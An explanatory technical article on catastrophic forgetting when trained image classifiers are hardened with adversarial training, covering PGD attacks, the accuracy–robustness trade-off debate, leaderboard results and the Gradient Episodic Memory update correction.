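# Catastrophic forgetting when a trained model is hardened against attacks, and gradient constraints that try to prevent it

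## Adversarial examples, hardening and forgetting

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps meant to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Once a model is in use, people often discover that an attacker can make it fail. For example, an image classifier may mislabel a photograph with invisible changes, or a chatbot may answer a harmful request that is cleverly worded. A common response is hardening, which means training the existing model further so that it resists such attacks.

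Training a network on something new can sharply worsen its performance on what it did well before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One family of remedies checks each training step against data the model already handles and alters the step if it would worsen performance on that data. How much any remedy can help depends on what caused the loss in performance, and forgetting is only one possible cause.

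### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within a stated limit, so that the model makes a mistake. The limit is usually written ε (epsilon). In the most common version, no pixel of an image may change by more than ε. A typical ε is 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a change that a person barely notices. Other versions limit the overall size of the change.

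Undefended networks do very badly under such attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that correctly classified 99.2% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. A simple attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) cut that to 6.4%, with an ε of 0.3 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and then moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction.

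Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the stronger attack that most later work uses. It has three steps:

1. Start from a random point inside the allowed region around the original image.
2. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Wherever a pixel now lies more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. Then return to step 2.

In symbols, with $x$ the original image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the weights, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ the putting-back in step 3 (the projection), one round is

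$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds with α = 2 and ε = 8. Seven moves of 2 could change a pixel by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated limit, and it is hard to interpret without knowing both. One defended CIFAR-10 network in the same experiments scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-round PGD and 45.8% against twenty-round PGD. Some evidence suggests that PGD is close to the strongest possible gradient-based attack. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on single images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, though they conceded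 that isolated worse points might still exist.

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization over changes $\delta$, and the defender solves the outer minimization over weights. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then makes an ordinary weight update on the altered images. Danskin's theorem implies that this update moves the weights in a direction that reduces the outer objective if the loss is smooth. Real networks violate this assumption, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in these experiments.

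### Three ways to add a defence

A developer who wants this protection can train a new network from random weights, as Mądry and colleagues did. Fine-tuning, which continues training from the weights already in use, takes less computation. The developer can also leave the weights unchanged and add a filter that rejects suspicious inputs before they reach the model, a step that coarsens an image so that tiny changes vanish, or extra input such as a standing instruction ahead of the user's text.

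Only fine-tuning can cause forgetting. A network trained from scratch has no earlier learning to lose, although it may be less accurate on clean inputs than an undefended one. A filter leaves the trained model unchanged but may block harmless inputs.

Fine-tuning a model is cheaper than retraining it from scratch on all the data, which companies often do but which takes a lot of computation, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. Another reason to fine-tune is that attacks keep changing. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, cite a test over a wide range of attack types in which the best available defence kept only 3.30% accuracy against the worst of them. They conclude that nobody can anticipate every attack before release, and that a good defence must include a fast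 way to update the deployed model. Their definition also requires each updated model to keep its resistance to the old attacks and its clean accuracy, and forgetting threatens both.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989, in an experiment described in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999). They taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, until it got all of them right. Then they taught it the 17 sums that include a two, without showing it the ones again. Correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. In an older experiment, people who learned two competing lists of word pairs forgot the first list only gradually.

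French attributes forgetting to the network storing everything in one set of shared weights. Learning the ones means finding weights that get the ones right. Learning the twos then changes those same weights, and the loss on the twos doesn't measure damage to the ones. The sharing can't simply be removed, because it also lets the network generalise to inputs it has never seen. The effects of many small updates on old knowledge do not roughly cancel out, although some early researchers had hoped they would. The network is large enough to learn both tasks, and Van de Ven and colleagues stress that it does so when the training mixes them.

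*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) measures forgetting as the best accuracy the model ever had on an old task minus its accuracy now. If accuracy on a task went from 0.7 to 0.8, then to 0.6 and 0.5 as training moved on to other tasks, forgetting is 0.3. For a single round of hardening, forgetting is clean accuracy before minus clean accuracy after.

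The measure counts wrong answers, which don't always mean that knowledge has been lost. French describes early work in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly, though later studies found deeper losses too. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a drop in performance often reflects a decline in "task alignment", roughly how well the model recognizes which task it should perform, while the underlying knowledge survives. The first steps of new training can cause this decline, and freezing the model's bottom layers reduced it substantially.

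### Families of remedies

Replay mixes old data into the new training, usually by adding the loss on a stored sample of old examples to the loss on the new ones. Distillation keeps a frozen copy of the old model and penalises the new model when its outputs or internal features differ from the copy's. Distillation needs no old labels, and Learning without Forgetting, a well-known version, needs no old inputs either, because it compares the two models on the new data.

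A penalty on weight change discourages movement away from the old weights $\theta^*$, typically through an added term

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old behaviour depends on weight $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known example, takes $F_i$ from the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities.

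Gradient constraints modify the update step rather than the loss function. The training program computes a gradient on reference data, a small stored sample that represents the behaviour to be preserved, and corrects any update that would, to first order, raise the loss on that data.

Any of these can protect too much, so that the model keeps its old skills but fails to learn the new one. Chaudhry and colleagues call this failure, the opposite of forgetting, intransigence. In hardening, an intransigent model would have excellent clean accuracy but remain as easy to attack as before.

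Catastrophic overfitting and gradient alignment, two terms from work on faster adversarial training, are distinct from catastrophic forgetting and the gradient constraints used against it. PGD is slow because every weight update requires several gradient computations for the attack, so some researchers train against one-step FGSM instead. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) examined how this fails in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around the 23rd pass through the data in their CIFAR-10 run, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The loss around each image had become so sharply curved that FGSM's straight-line estimate no longer found the damaging changes, so the network was learning to resist an ineffective attack. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and it destroys the new defence rather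 than an old ability. Their method against it, GradAlign, encourages the gradient at an image to point the same way as the gradient at a random point nearby. GradAlign compares gradients with respect to the pixels, whereas methods against forgetting compare the gradients of an old and a new loss with respect to the weights.

### Three possible causes of a drop after hardening

Suppose a classifier loses five points of clean accuracy after hardening. One explanation is interference, in which the updates disturbed weights the old behaviour depended on, although another setting of the weights would have preserved that behaviour and still resisted attacks. This is forgetting in the strict sense, and the remedies above address it.

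Another explanation is that the two goals conflict. Part of a classifier's clean accuracy may come from faint patterns that an attacker can erase within ε, and a classifier that uses them cannot resist the attack. Theorists have proved that for some kinds of data, no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The conflict can also depend on the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, though networks of the same size learned well from unaltered images. When the goals conflict in these ways, protecting old knowledge can only move the model along the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

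The remaining possible cause is that the fine-tuning data is too narrow. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer the cleanest evidence that this matters. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on two groups of invented biographies until it recalled every fact. Then they fine-tuned it on new people only. When the new answers overlapped with those of both old groups, recall of both declined slowly and steadily. When the new answers overlapped with those of only one group, recall of the other group collapsed almost at once, partly recovered without any further training on those facts, and then gradually declined.

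Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to concentrated answers, which all pull in one direction. Each update then shifts the internal representation of every fact, old and new, by about the same amount towards the new answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so they are hidden rather than erased, and subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse. The slow erosion comes from changes specific to individual facts, which accumulate. A set of harmful requests that all call for a refusal is similarly concentrated, so a similar collapse seems plausible in safety training, but the study did not test hardening. Narrow data also cause damage through the shared weights, so this cause is not clearly separate from interference. The practical difference is that broader new data might fix the problem without any protection of old knowledge.

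### What joint training can tell

Joint training, in which the model learns from old and new data together, is the usual way to tell these causes apart. If the jointly trained model does well on both, the network has room for both and the goals do not conflict much, so the drop came from how the model was fine-tuned. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) adds that the joint solution need not be far from the sequential one. When joint and sequential training started from similar conditions, a straight path of low error through the space of weights connected their solutions.

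However, the success of joint training does not show whether forgetting comes from interference or from narrow hardening data, because mixing in old examples both protects the old behaviour and broadens the data. Training on more varied hardening data without old examples would help to distinguish the two causes, as would measuring how quickly the model recovers when briefly retrained on a few old examples.

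If the jointly trained model also loses clean accuracy, that suggests the two goals conflict, but the drop can overstate how much loss is unavoidable. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) states the standard view that joint training gives the best compromise the model's capacity allows, and so sets an upper bound for training in sequence. Wu, Tran and colleagues (2022) found exceptions in *Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?* They trained networks to give similar internal representations to different altered versions of the same CIFAR-10 image, then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier that used those representations. With cropping as the only alteration, accuracy was 53.60%. Adding mirror-flips jointly lowered it to 50.52%, while learning flips after crops, with distillation, gave 52.62%. After five kinds of alteration, the joint model reached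 50.55% and the sequential models reached between 52.24% and 60.90%, depending on the order.

The gap between joint and sequential training can also overstate forgetting. In *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) split image collections at random into four parts and trained a network on each part in turn. They stored a copy of the network after each part and let a simple classifier use all the copies at once, so that nothing learned could be lost. Training on the accumulated data still gave better results. They attribute this remaining gap to co-observation, meaning that some useful features emerge only when the network sees the data together. Distillation roughly matched the stored copies, while replay with about 30% of the old data closed half of the remaining gap. So when replay beats distillation in a hardening experiment, the advantage may come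 partly or wholly from co-observation rather than better retention. Co-observation probably matters less for a large pre-trained model that gets only light fine-tuning, where Hess and colleagues expect forgetting to dominate.

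## What adversarial training costs an image classifier

The standard early figures for this loss of accuracy come from CIFAR-10. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide image network in the ordinary way, it classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. Adversarial training lowered that by 7.9 points, to 87.3%, but gave the network 45.8% accuracy against twenty-round PGD. On MNIST, accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, even though the attacker could change each pixel by far more.

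Those results date from 2017, and defences have improved a lot since. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks them by robust accuracy on common tests. Its main test is AutoAttack, which combines attacks that use the network's gradients with attacks that only query it. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, developers could tune a defence to AutoAttack, so the maintainers also invite results from attacks designed against a specific model. One defence on the list had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 7.40% under a different set of attacks.

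In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, with ε = 8. The undefended network on the same list had 94.78% and 0.0%. The gap in clean accuracy is only 1.1 points, but this understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the robust network is much larger and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The top entry for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes instead of ten, had only 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

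### Hardening a network that is already trained

These comparisons are all between separately trained networks, so they don't show what happens when an already trained classifier is hardened. In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) took networks trained on unaltered images and fine-tuned them on PGD examples for only ten passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started small, rose over the first few passes and then fell quickly. They intended the slow start to stop the network from forgetting unaltered images, and the fast decay to stop it from overfitting, which means fitting the training images at the expense of new ones.

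Clean accuracy still fell. On CIFAR-100 it dropped from 82% to 68.15%, while robust accuracy rose from zero to 23.29%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, clean accuracy fell from 76.04% to 69.5% and robust accuracy rose from 0.13% to 43.0%, with a smaller ε of 2. On CIFAR-10, the hardened network had 88.15% clean accuracy, compared with 95.01% for an undefended network of slightly different depth. This suggests a loss of about seven points, though it is not a true before-and-after comparison.

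Adversarial training can produce a loss of this size without any forgetting. Jeddi and colleagues also list results for adversarial training from random weights, where there is no earlier training to forget. On CIFAR-100, a network of the same design trained that way had 62% clean accuracy, about six points below the fine-tuned one, and its robust accuracy was lower too. On ImageNet, the network trained from random weights had 68.0% clean accuracy, slightly below the fine-tuned network's 69.5%, but two points more robust accuracy. The fine-tuned networks may still have forgotten something, since similar losses can have different causes, but a 14-point drop is weak evidence that they did.

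Overfitting explains their own results better than forgetting does. Starting several times from the same pre-trained CIFAR-10 network, they varied how long the learning rate stayed at each level before they halved it. When it stayed longer, robust accuracy rose on the training images, but both clean and robust accuracy fell on the test images. If the network had only been forgetting how to classify clean images as it learned to resist attacks, robust accuracy on the test images should have risen. This comparison didn't vary the slow start, the part of the schedule meant to prevent forgetting.

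A network keeps at least some of what it learned before hardening. One of the ImageNet networks had been trained on a very large additional collection of images before fine-tuning, which used only the ordinary ImageNet training set. After hardening, it had 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy, against 69.5% and 43.0% for the network without the additional images. Jeddi and colleagues do not report the first network's clean accuracy before hardening, so it is unknown how much clean accuracy that network lost.

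### The argument that the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that some loss may be inherent in the task. They constructed a simple classification problem in which no classifier, however someone trains it, can be both very accurate and very robust. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ numerical features:

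$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The first feature is strong and agrees with the label with probability $p$, say 95%. The others are weak. Each is a random number with variance 1 whose mean is shifted towards the label by a small amount $\eta$.

A single weak feature is barely better than chance, but the average of many is accurate. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each has the correct sign about 51% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. So a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the weak features and give the strong one little weight.

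Now an attacker may change every feature by up to ε = 2η, which is 0.06 here. Shifting all the weak features by that much against the label makes them look exactly as if they came from the opposite class, so their average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, barely changes.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

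$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta \qquad \text{whenever } \varepsilon \ge 2\eta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is $0.01 \times 0.95/0.05 = 0.19$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

The 19% figure comes from cases where the two kinds of feature disagree. In unaltered data, the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, and the weak features then indicate the correct label. A classifier with an error rate of at most 1% can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases. Under attack, the strong feature is right 95% of the time while the weak features indicate the wrong label. The classifier can't distinguish these examples from the earlier disagreements, so it still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

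In this example, giving up four points of clean accuracy raises the ceiling on robust accuracy from 19% to 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches that ceiling, with clean and robust accuracy both at 95%. The trade-off does not involve forgetting, and Tsipras and colleagues stress that it would persist even with unlimited training examples.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions, though. The strong feature must sometimes be wrong, because with $p = 1$ there would be no trade-off. The attacker must be able to reverse every weak feature. The weak features also come from bell curves with no upper or lower limit, so the two classes overlap. The authors acknowledge that the construction assumes no classifier can be both very accurate and robust.

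Tsipras and colleagues give some evidence that real data resemble the data assumed in the theorem. They trained simple linear classifiers on MNIST, adding features starting with those most correlated with the label. Adding the weaker features raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. They also make a more modest claim that doesn't depend on the theorem. Even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a dataset, current networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features, which hardening removes.

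### The reply from separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the classes in real image datasets are close enough to force a trade-off. For each image they found the nearest image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference at any pixel. In the CIFAR-10 training set, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the smallest such distance was 0.212. The usual ε of 8 is about 0.031 on that scale, so two images of different classes would stay well apart even if an attacker moved each towards the other by the full ε. The same held for MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet, after they removed a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.

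If every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes of up to $r$ must exist. It works by assigning each image to the class with the nearest member:

1. An unaltered image of a cat is at distance 0 from the class of cats and at least $2r$ from every other class.
2. An attacker moves the image by less than $r$.
3. The image is now less than $r$ from the class of cats and still more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

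For CIFAR-10, half the class separation of 0.212 is 0.106, more than three times the usual ε. Yang and colleagues conclude that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not describe real image classification. The classes in the theorem overlap, and its bound holds only if the attacker can move each weak feature by at least the distance between the two class averages. In image experiments, ε is much smaller than the separation between classes.

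This is a good answer to the claim that every possible classifier must face the trade-off, but it is little evidence that developers can train one that avoids it. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible cat image, and a developer has only a few thousand. The proof's guarantee doesn't cover a classifier that uses only the training images. Yang and colleagues concede that their measurements on finite collections don't imply perfect accuracy on all images of the same kind, although the separation also held between test images and training images. The more modest claim by Tsipras and colleagues still stands, since existing training methods may produce classifiers that rely on fragile features even where a better classifier exists.

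Yang and colleagues trace the problem to poor generalisation, meaning how well a network does on images it has not trained on. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of unaltered training images and about 93% of training images under a ten-round PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network therefore had enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on its training images, but it could not do the same on new ones. An ordinary network's clean accuracy also fell on test images, but by only 6 points, compared with 16 for the adversarially trained network.

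If poor generalisation causes the loss of accuracy, standard ways to improve generalisation should reduce it. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, with several methods. One was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on the unaltered and altered versions of an image. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of one TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10%, and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. The ordinary network with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy, so about half of the original gap remained. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10, where dropout raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training by 1.7 points and slightly lowered its robust accuracy.

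Adding unaltered images to the training does not close the gap either. Tsipras and colleagues still found the drop when each batch contained both kinds of image. Yang and colleagues tested a method that minimises a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses, which amounts to joint training. On CIFAR-10, its best clean accuracy was 85.11%, against 83.51% for plain adversarial training and 93.81% for ordinary training. Since even joint training lost almost nine points, forgetting probably explains only a small part of the usual drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, at least with this amount of data.

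### More data narrows the gap

The RobustBench leaderboard gives the clearest evidence that the loss depends on the amount of training data. The entries below all use the same large design, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10.

| Additional training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Images from outside CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
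| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better image generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows are the best comparison because they come from the same paper. Additional images raised clean accuracy by almost six points and robust accuracy by almost nine. The other rows differ in training method as well as data, so they don't isolate the effect of either. They do suggest that the quality of synthetic images matters more than their number, since results were much better with 50 million images from the newer generator than with 100 million from an older one.

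Larger networks also help, mainly with robustness. When one group trained networks on the same 100 million synthetic images, going from a small network to WideResNet-70-16 raised clean accuracy from 87.35% to 88.74% and robust accuracy from 58.50% to 66.10%.

Clean and robust accuracy rose together, so the earlier networks cannot have been at an unavoidable limit. A limit might still exist at higher accuracies. The best robust accuracy on the leaderboard is 73.71%, far below the near-perfect robustness that the separation of classes allows in principle. The undefended network in the comparison was trained without additional data, and might also have improved with it.

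Tsipras and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend when they trained networks on subsets of various sizes. With very few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but as the subsets grew, this benefit became a loss. The two results are compatible if ordinary training gains accuracy faster from the first few tens of thousands of images. Adversarial training can then catch up once ordinary training approaches its ceiling, which is around 95% on CIFAR-10 for these networks.

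One leaderboard entry avoids most of the loss by combining the outputs of a robust network and a more accurate one without retraining either. It had 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. A developer who can run two networks may be able to leave the original classifier's weights unchanged, which would prevent forgetting.

### Forgetting between stages of adversarial training

Forgetting might also occur within adversarial training. The attack targets the current weights, so the adversarial examples change as the weights change. In *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, Wang and Ding (2025) treat the stages of one training run as successive tasks and ask whether the network still resists the examples it resisted earlier.

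They divided each run into five equal stages. During each stage they saved adversarial examples that the network classified correctly, so accuracy on each set started at 100%. They then tested the finished network on all five sets. The table gives their results for attacks with a limit of 8 per pixel, and its last column shows the average after a remedy described below. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

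| Dataset | Accuracy on stage 1 set | Accuracy on stage 5 set | Average over five sets | Average with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.36% | 90.21% | 89.97% | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.74% | 89.35% | 86.51% | 93.48% |
| SVHN | 88.61% | 90.18% | 91.33% | 96.66% |
| TinyImageNet | 58.98% | 75.83% | 75.62% | 83.73% |

Wang and Ding also report a forgetting score, which is meant to be the usual measure averaged over all stages but the last. Nearly all the published scores equal 100 minus the average in the table, so they add no information.

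The finished networks clearly misclassify many examples that they once classified correctly, but it is less clear that later training caused them to forget. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified about 10% of the examples from the final stage, which had no later stage after it, and only slightly more of those from the first. The way Wang and Ding chose the examples may partly explain this. An image whose classification flips back and forth during training enters the set when the network happens to be right, so it can later count as a loss but never as a gain. The evidence for forgetting over time is stronger on CIFAR-100 and especially TinyImageNet, where the network did much worse on the oldest set than on the newest.

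A second experiment saved a complete set of adversarial examples at the end of each stage, then trained a new network on these fixed sets one after another. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first set fell from 93.30% to 42.24%, which is forgetting in the usual sense. Normal adversarial training is less severe because it continually generates new examples and never trains to completion on one fixed set.

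Their remedy is a form of distillation in which the network learns from earlier versions of itself. Every 20 passes through the data, the training program saves a copy. From then on, an additional term penalises the current network when its output probabilities on an adversarial example $x'$ differ from those of the saved copies:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \frac{\lambda}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h_{\theta_j}(x')\,\|\,h_\theta(x')\big)$$

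Here $h_{\theta_j}$ is the $j$-th saved copy, $h_\theta$ is the current network, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their output probabilities are, and $\lambda$, set to 0.5, controls the strength of the penalty. The weight $w_j$ is the probability that the saved copy assigns to the true label. Early copies often misclassify adversarial examples, so this weighting limits how much of their error the current network learns.

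The method improved robustness on all four datasets. With plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.70% to 51.63%. The gain was smaller for stronger baselines. When Wang and Ding added the method to a larger network trained with a million synthetic images, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 63.31% to 63.97%.

Less forgetting probably doesn't account for the whole gain. If forgetting adversarial examples made the network less robust, replaying them should help, but when Wang and Ding replayed examples from a store of 500,000, AutoAttack accuracy rose by only about a tenth of a point, to 47.81%. Learning without Forgetting, which also uses distillation, reached 50.45%. Distillation may help for another reason, perhaps because earlier copies of the network provide steadier targets. In a comparison using TRADES on a larger network, keeping a running average of the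 weights raised AutoAttack accuracy from 53.00% to 53.76%. The full remedy reached 54.31%, so the running average alone achieved more than half of that gain.

The method had a mixed effect on clean accuracy. With plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 85.29% to 84.45%, although Wang and Ding say the method maintains it. With TRADES, it rose from 83.25% to 84.86%. Elastic weight consolidation, Learning without Forgetting and replay all lowered clean accuracy under PGD training, and replay lowered it by two to three points.

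Late in training, any forgetting between stages damaged the network's new defence rather than its ability to classify ordinary images. Between the point of highest robustness and the end of a TRADES run on CIFAR-10, accuracy against twenty-round PGD fell from 53.29% to 50.01%, while clean accuracy rose from 83.25% to 84.36%. The remedy reduced the fall in robustness to about half a point.

Wang and Ding also trained their networks adversarially from random weights, so the networks had no earlier clean accuracy to lose. A direct test for a deployed classifier would start from its existing weights and compare hardening on adversarial examples alone with joint training. Jeddi and colleagues tested only hardening on adversarial examples alone, and Yang and colleagues tested joint training on networks with no earlier model to preserve.

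## Gradient Episodic Memory and its successors

Rules for correcting weight updates come from research on continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and must keep performing well on the earlier ones. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced the best-known rule, GEM. It applies directly to hardening, with ordinary inputs as the old task and attacked inputs as the new one.

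### Deriving the constraint

The goal is for no weight update to raise the loss on the reference data. Let $L_{\text{ref}}$ be that loss and $g_{\text{ref}}$ its gradient with respect to the weights. Each update moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta z$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $z$ is the vector used for the update. In ordinary training, $z$ is simply $g$, the gradient of the new loss. For a small step,

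$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta z) \approx L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle z, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. To first order, the loss on the reference data stays level or falls exactly when

$$\langle z, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle \ge 0.$$

The angle between the two vectors must be at most 90 degrees. The old and new losses conflict when the angle for $g$ itself is larger than that.

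Lopez-Paz and Ranzato state that the derivation assumes that the loss is close to linear over a single step and that the stored examples represent the old task well. If the loss curves sharply, it can still rise.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato started with a looser requirement, that the loss on the stored examples never exceed its value at the start of the new task. Under the step-by-step rule, the loss also may not rise again after it has fallen, but training doesn't require a copy of the old network for comparison. Both versions allow the old loss to fall, so performance on old tasks can improve during the new training. They argue that distillation would prevent such improvement because it holds the old outputs fixed.

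### The correction with one reference gradient

When $g$ breaks the rule, GEM replaces it with the closest vector that satisfies it, so that the new training changes as little as possible. With a single reference gradient, this vector has a simple formula:

$$z = g - \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\langle g_{\text{ref}}, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}\, g_{\text{ref}} \qquad \text{if } \langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle < 0, \text{ and otherwise } z = g.$$

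The formula removes the part of $g$ that points against $g_{\text{ref}}$ and keeps the rest. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) based Averaged GEM (A-GEM) on it in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*. They prove that the closest vector must be $g$ plus some multiple of $g_{\text{ref}}$. The smallest multiple that raises the inner product to zero gives the formula.

Take a network with only two weights. Suppose the gradient of the hardening loss is $a = (2, -3)$ and the gradient of the clean loss is $c = (2, 2)$. The calculation goes as follows:

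1. The inner product of $a$ and $c$ is $2 \times 2 + (-3) \times 2 = -2$, so the gradients conflict.
2. The inner product of $c$ with itself is 8, and $-2/8 = -0.25$.
3. The corrected vector is $a + 0.25c = (2.5, -2.5)$, whose inner product with $c$ is zero.

With a step size of 0.1, an update along $a$ would raise the clean loss by 0.2 to first order and lower the hardening loss by 1.3. The corrected update leaves the clean loss unchanged and still lowers the hardening loss by 1.25.

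The correction removes little progress here because the gradients are nearly perpendicular. In general, it reduces first-order progress on the new loss by a fraction $\cos^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. In the example, the angle is about 101 degrees and the reduction is about 4%. At 135 degrees, the reduction would be half. At 180 degrees, where clean accuracy and robustness are directly opposed, the correction would leave no update, so the constraint would protect clean accuracy by stopping the hardening.

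### Several constraints at once

GEM keeps a separate set of examples for each old task and applies a separate constraint to each. If $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss on the examples from old task $k$, the corrected vector solves

$$\min_{z}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|g - z\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle z, g_k\rangle \ge 0 \ \text{ for every old task } k.$$

This is a quadratic program, meaning it minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints. The vector $z$ has one entry per weight, so it has 1,109,240 entries for the network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used on CIFAR-100. Solving for all of them at every step would take far too long.

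An equivalent problem, called the dual, is much smaller. The solution always has the form $z = g + \sum_k v_k g_k$, with no $v_k$ below zero, so the program only needs to find one number per old task:

$$\min_{v \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|g + \sum_k v_k\, g_k\Big\|^2.$$

With 20 tasks, that means at most 19 numbers. Each $v_k$ is zero unless the constraint for task $k$ actually restricts the update.

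The original paper has a sign error in its version of this problem. *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory* (Zhou and Li, 2021) corrects it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined the rows of a matrix $G$ as the negated reference gradients, but wrote the rest of the derivation as if they were not negated. In the two-weight example, the printed equations give $v = 0$, which leaves the conflict uncorrected, while Zhou and Li's equations give $v = 0.25$, as above. Deleting the minus sign from the definition of $G$ would also fix the derivation.

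The mistake is probably only in the text, since GEM's good results would be hard to explain if the method worked as printed. It would do nothing about conflicts and would remove the helpful part of $g$ when the gradients agreed. Several later papers copied the misprint, including the one that introduced A-GEM, so anyone implementing the method from the equations should check the signs.

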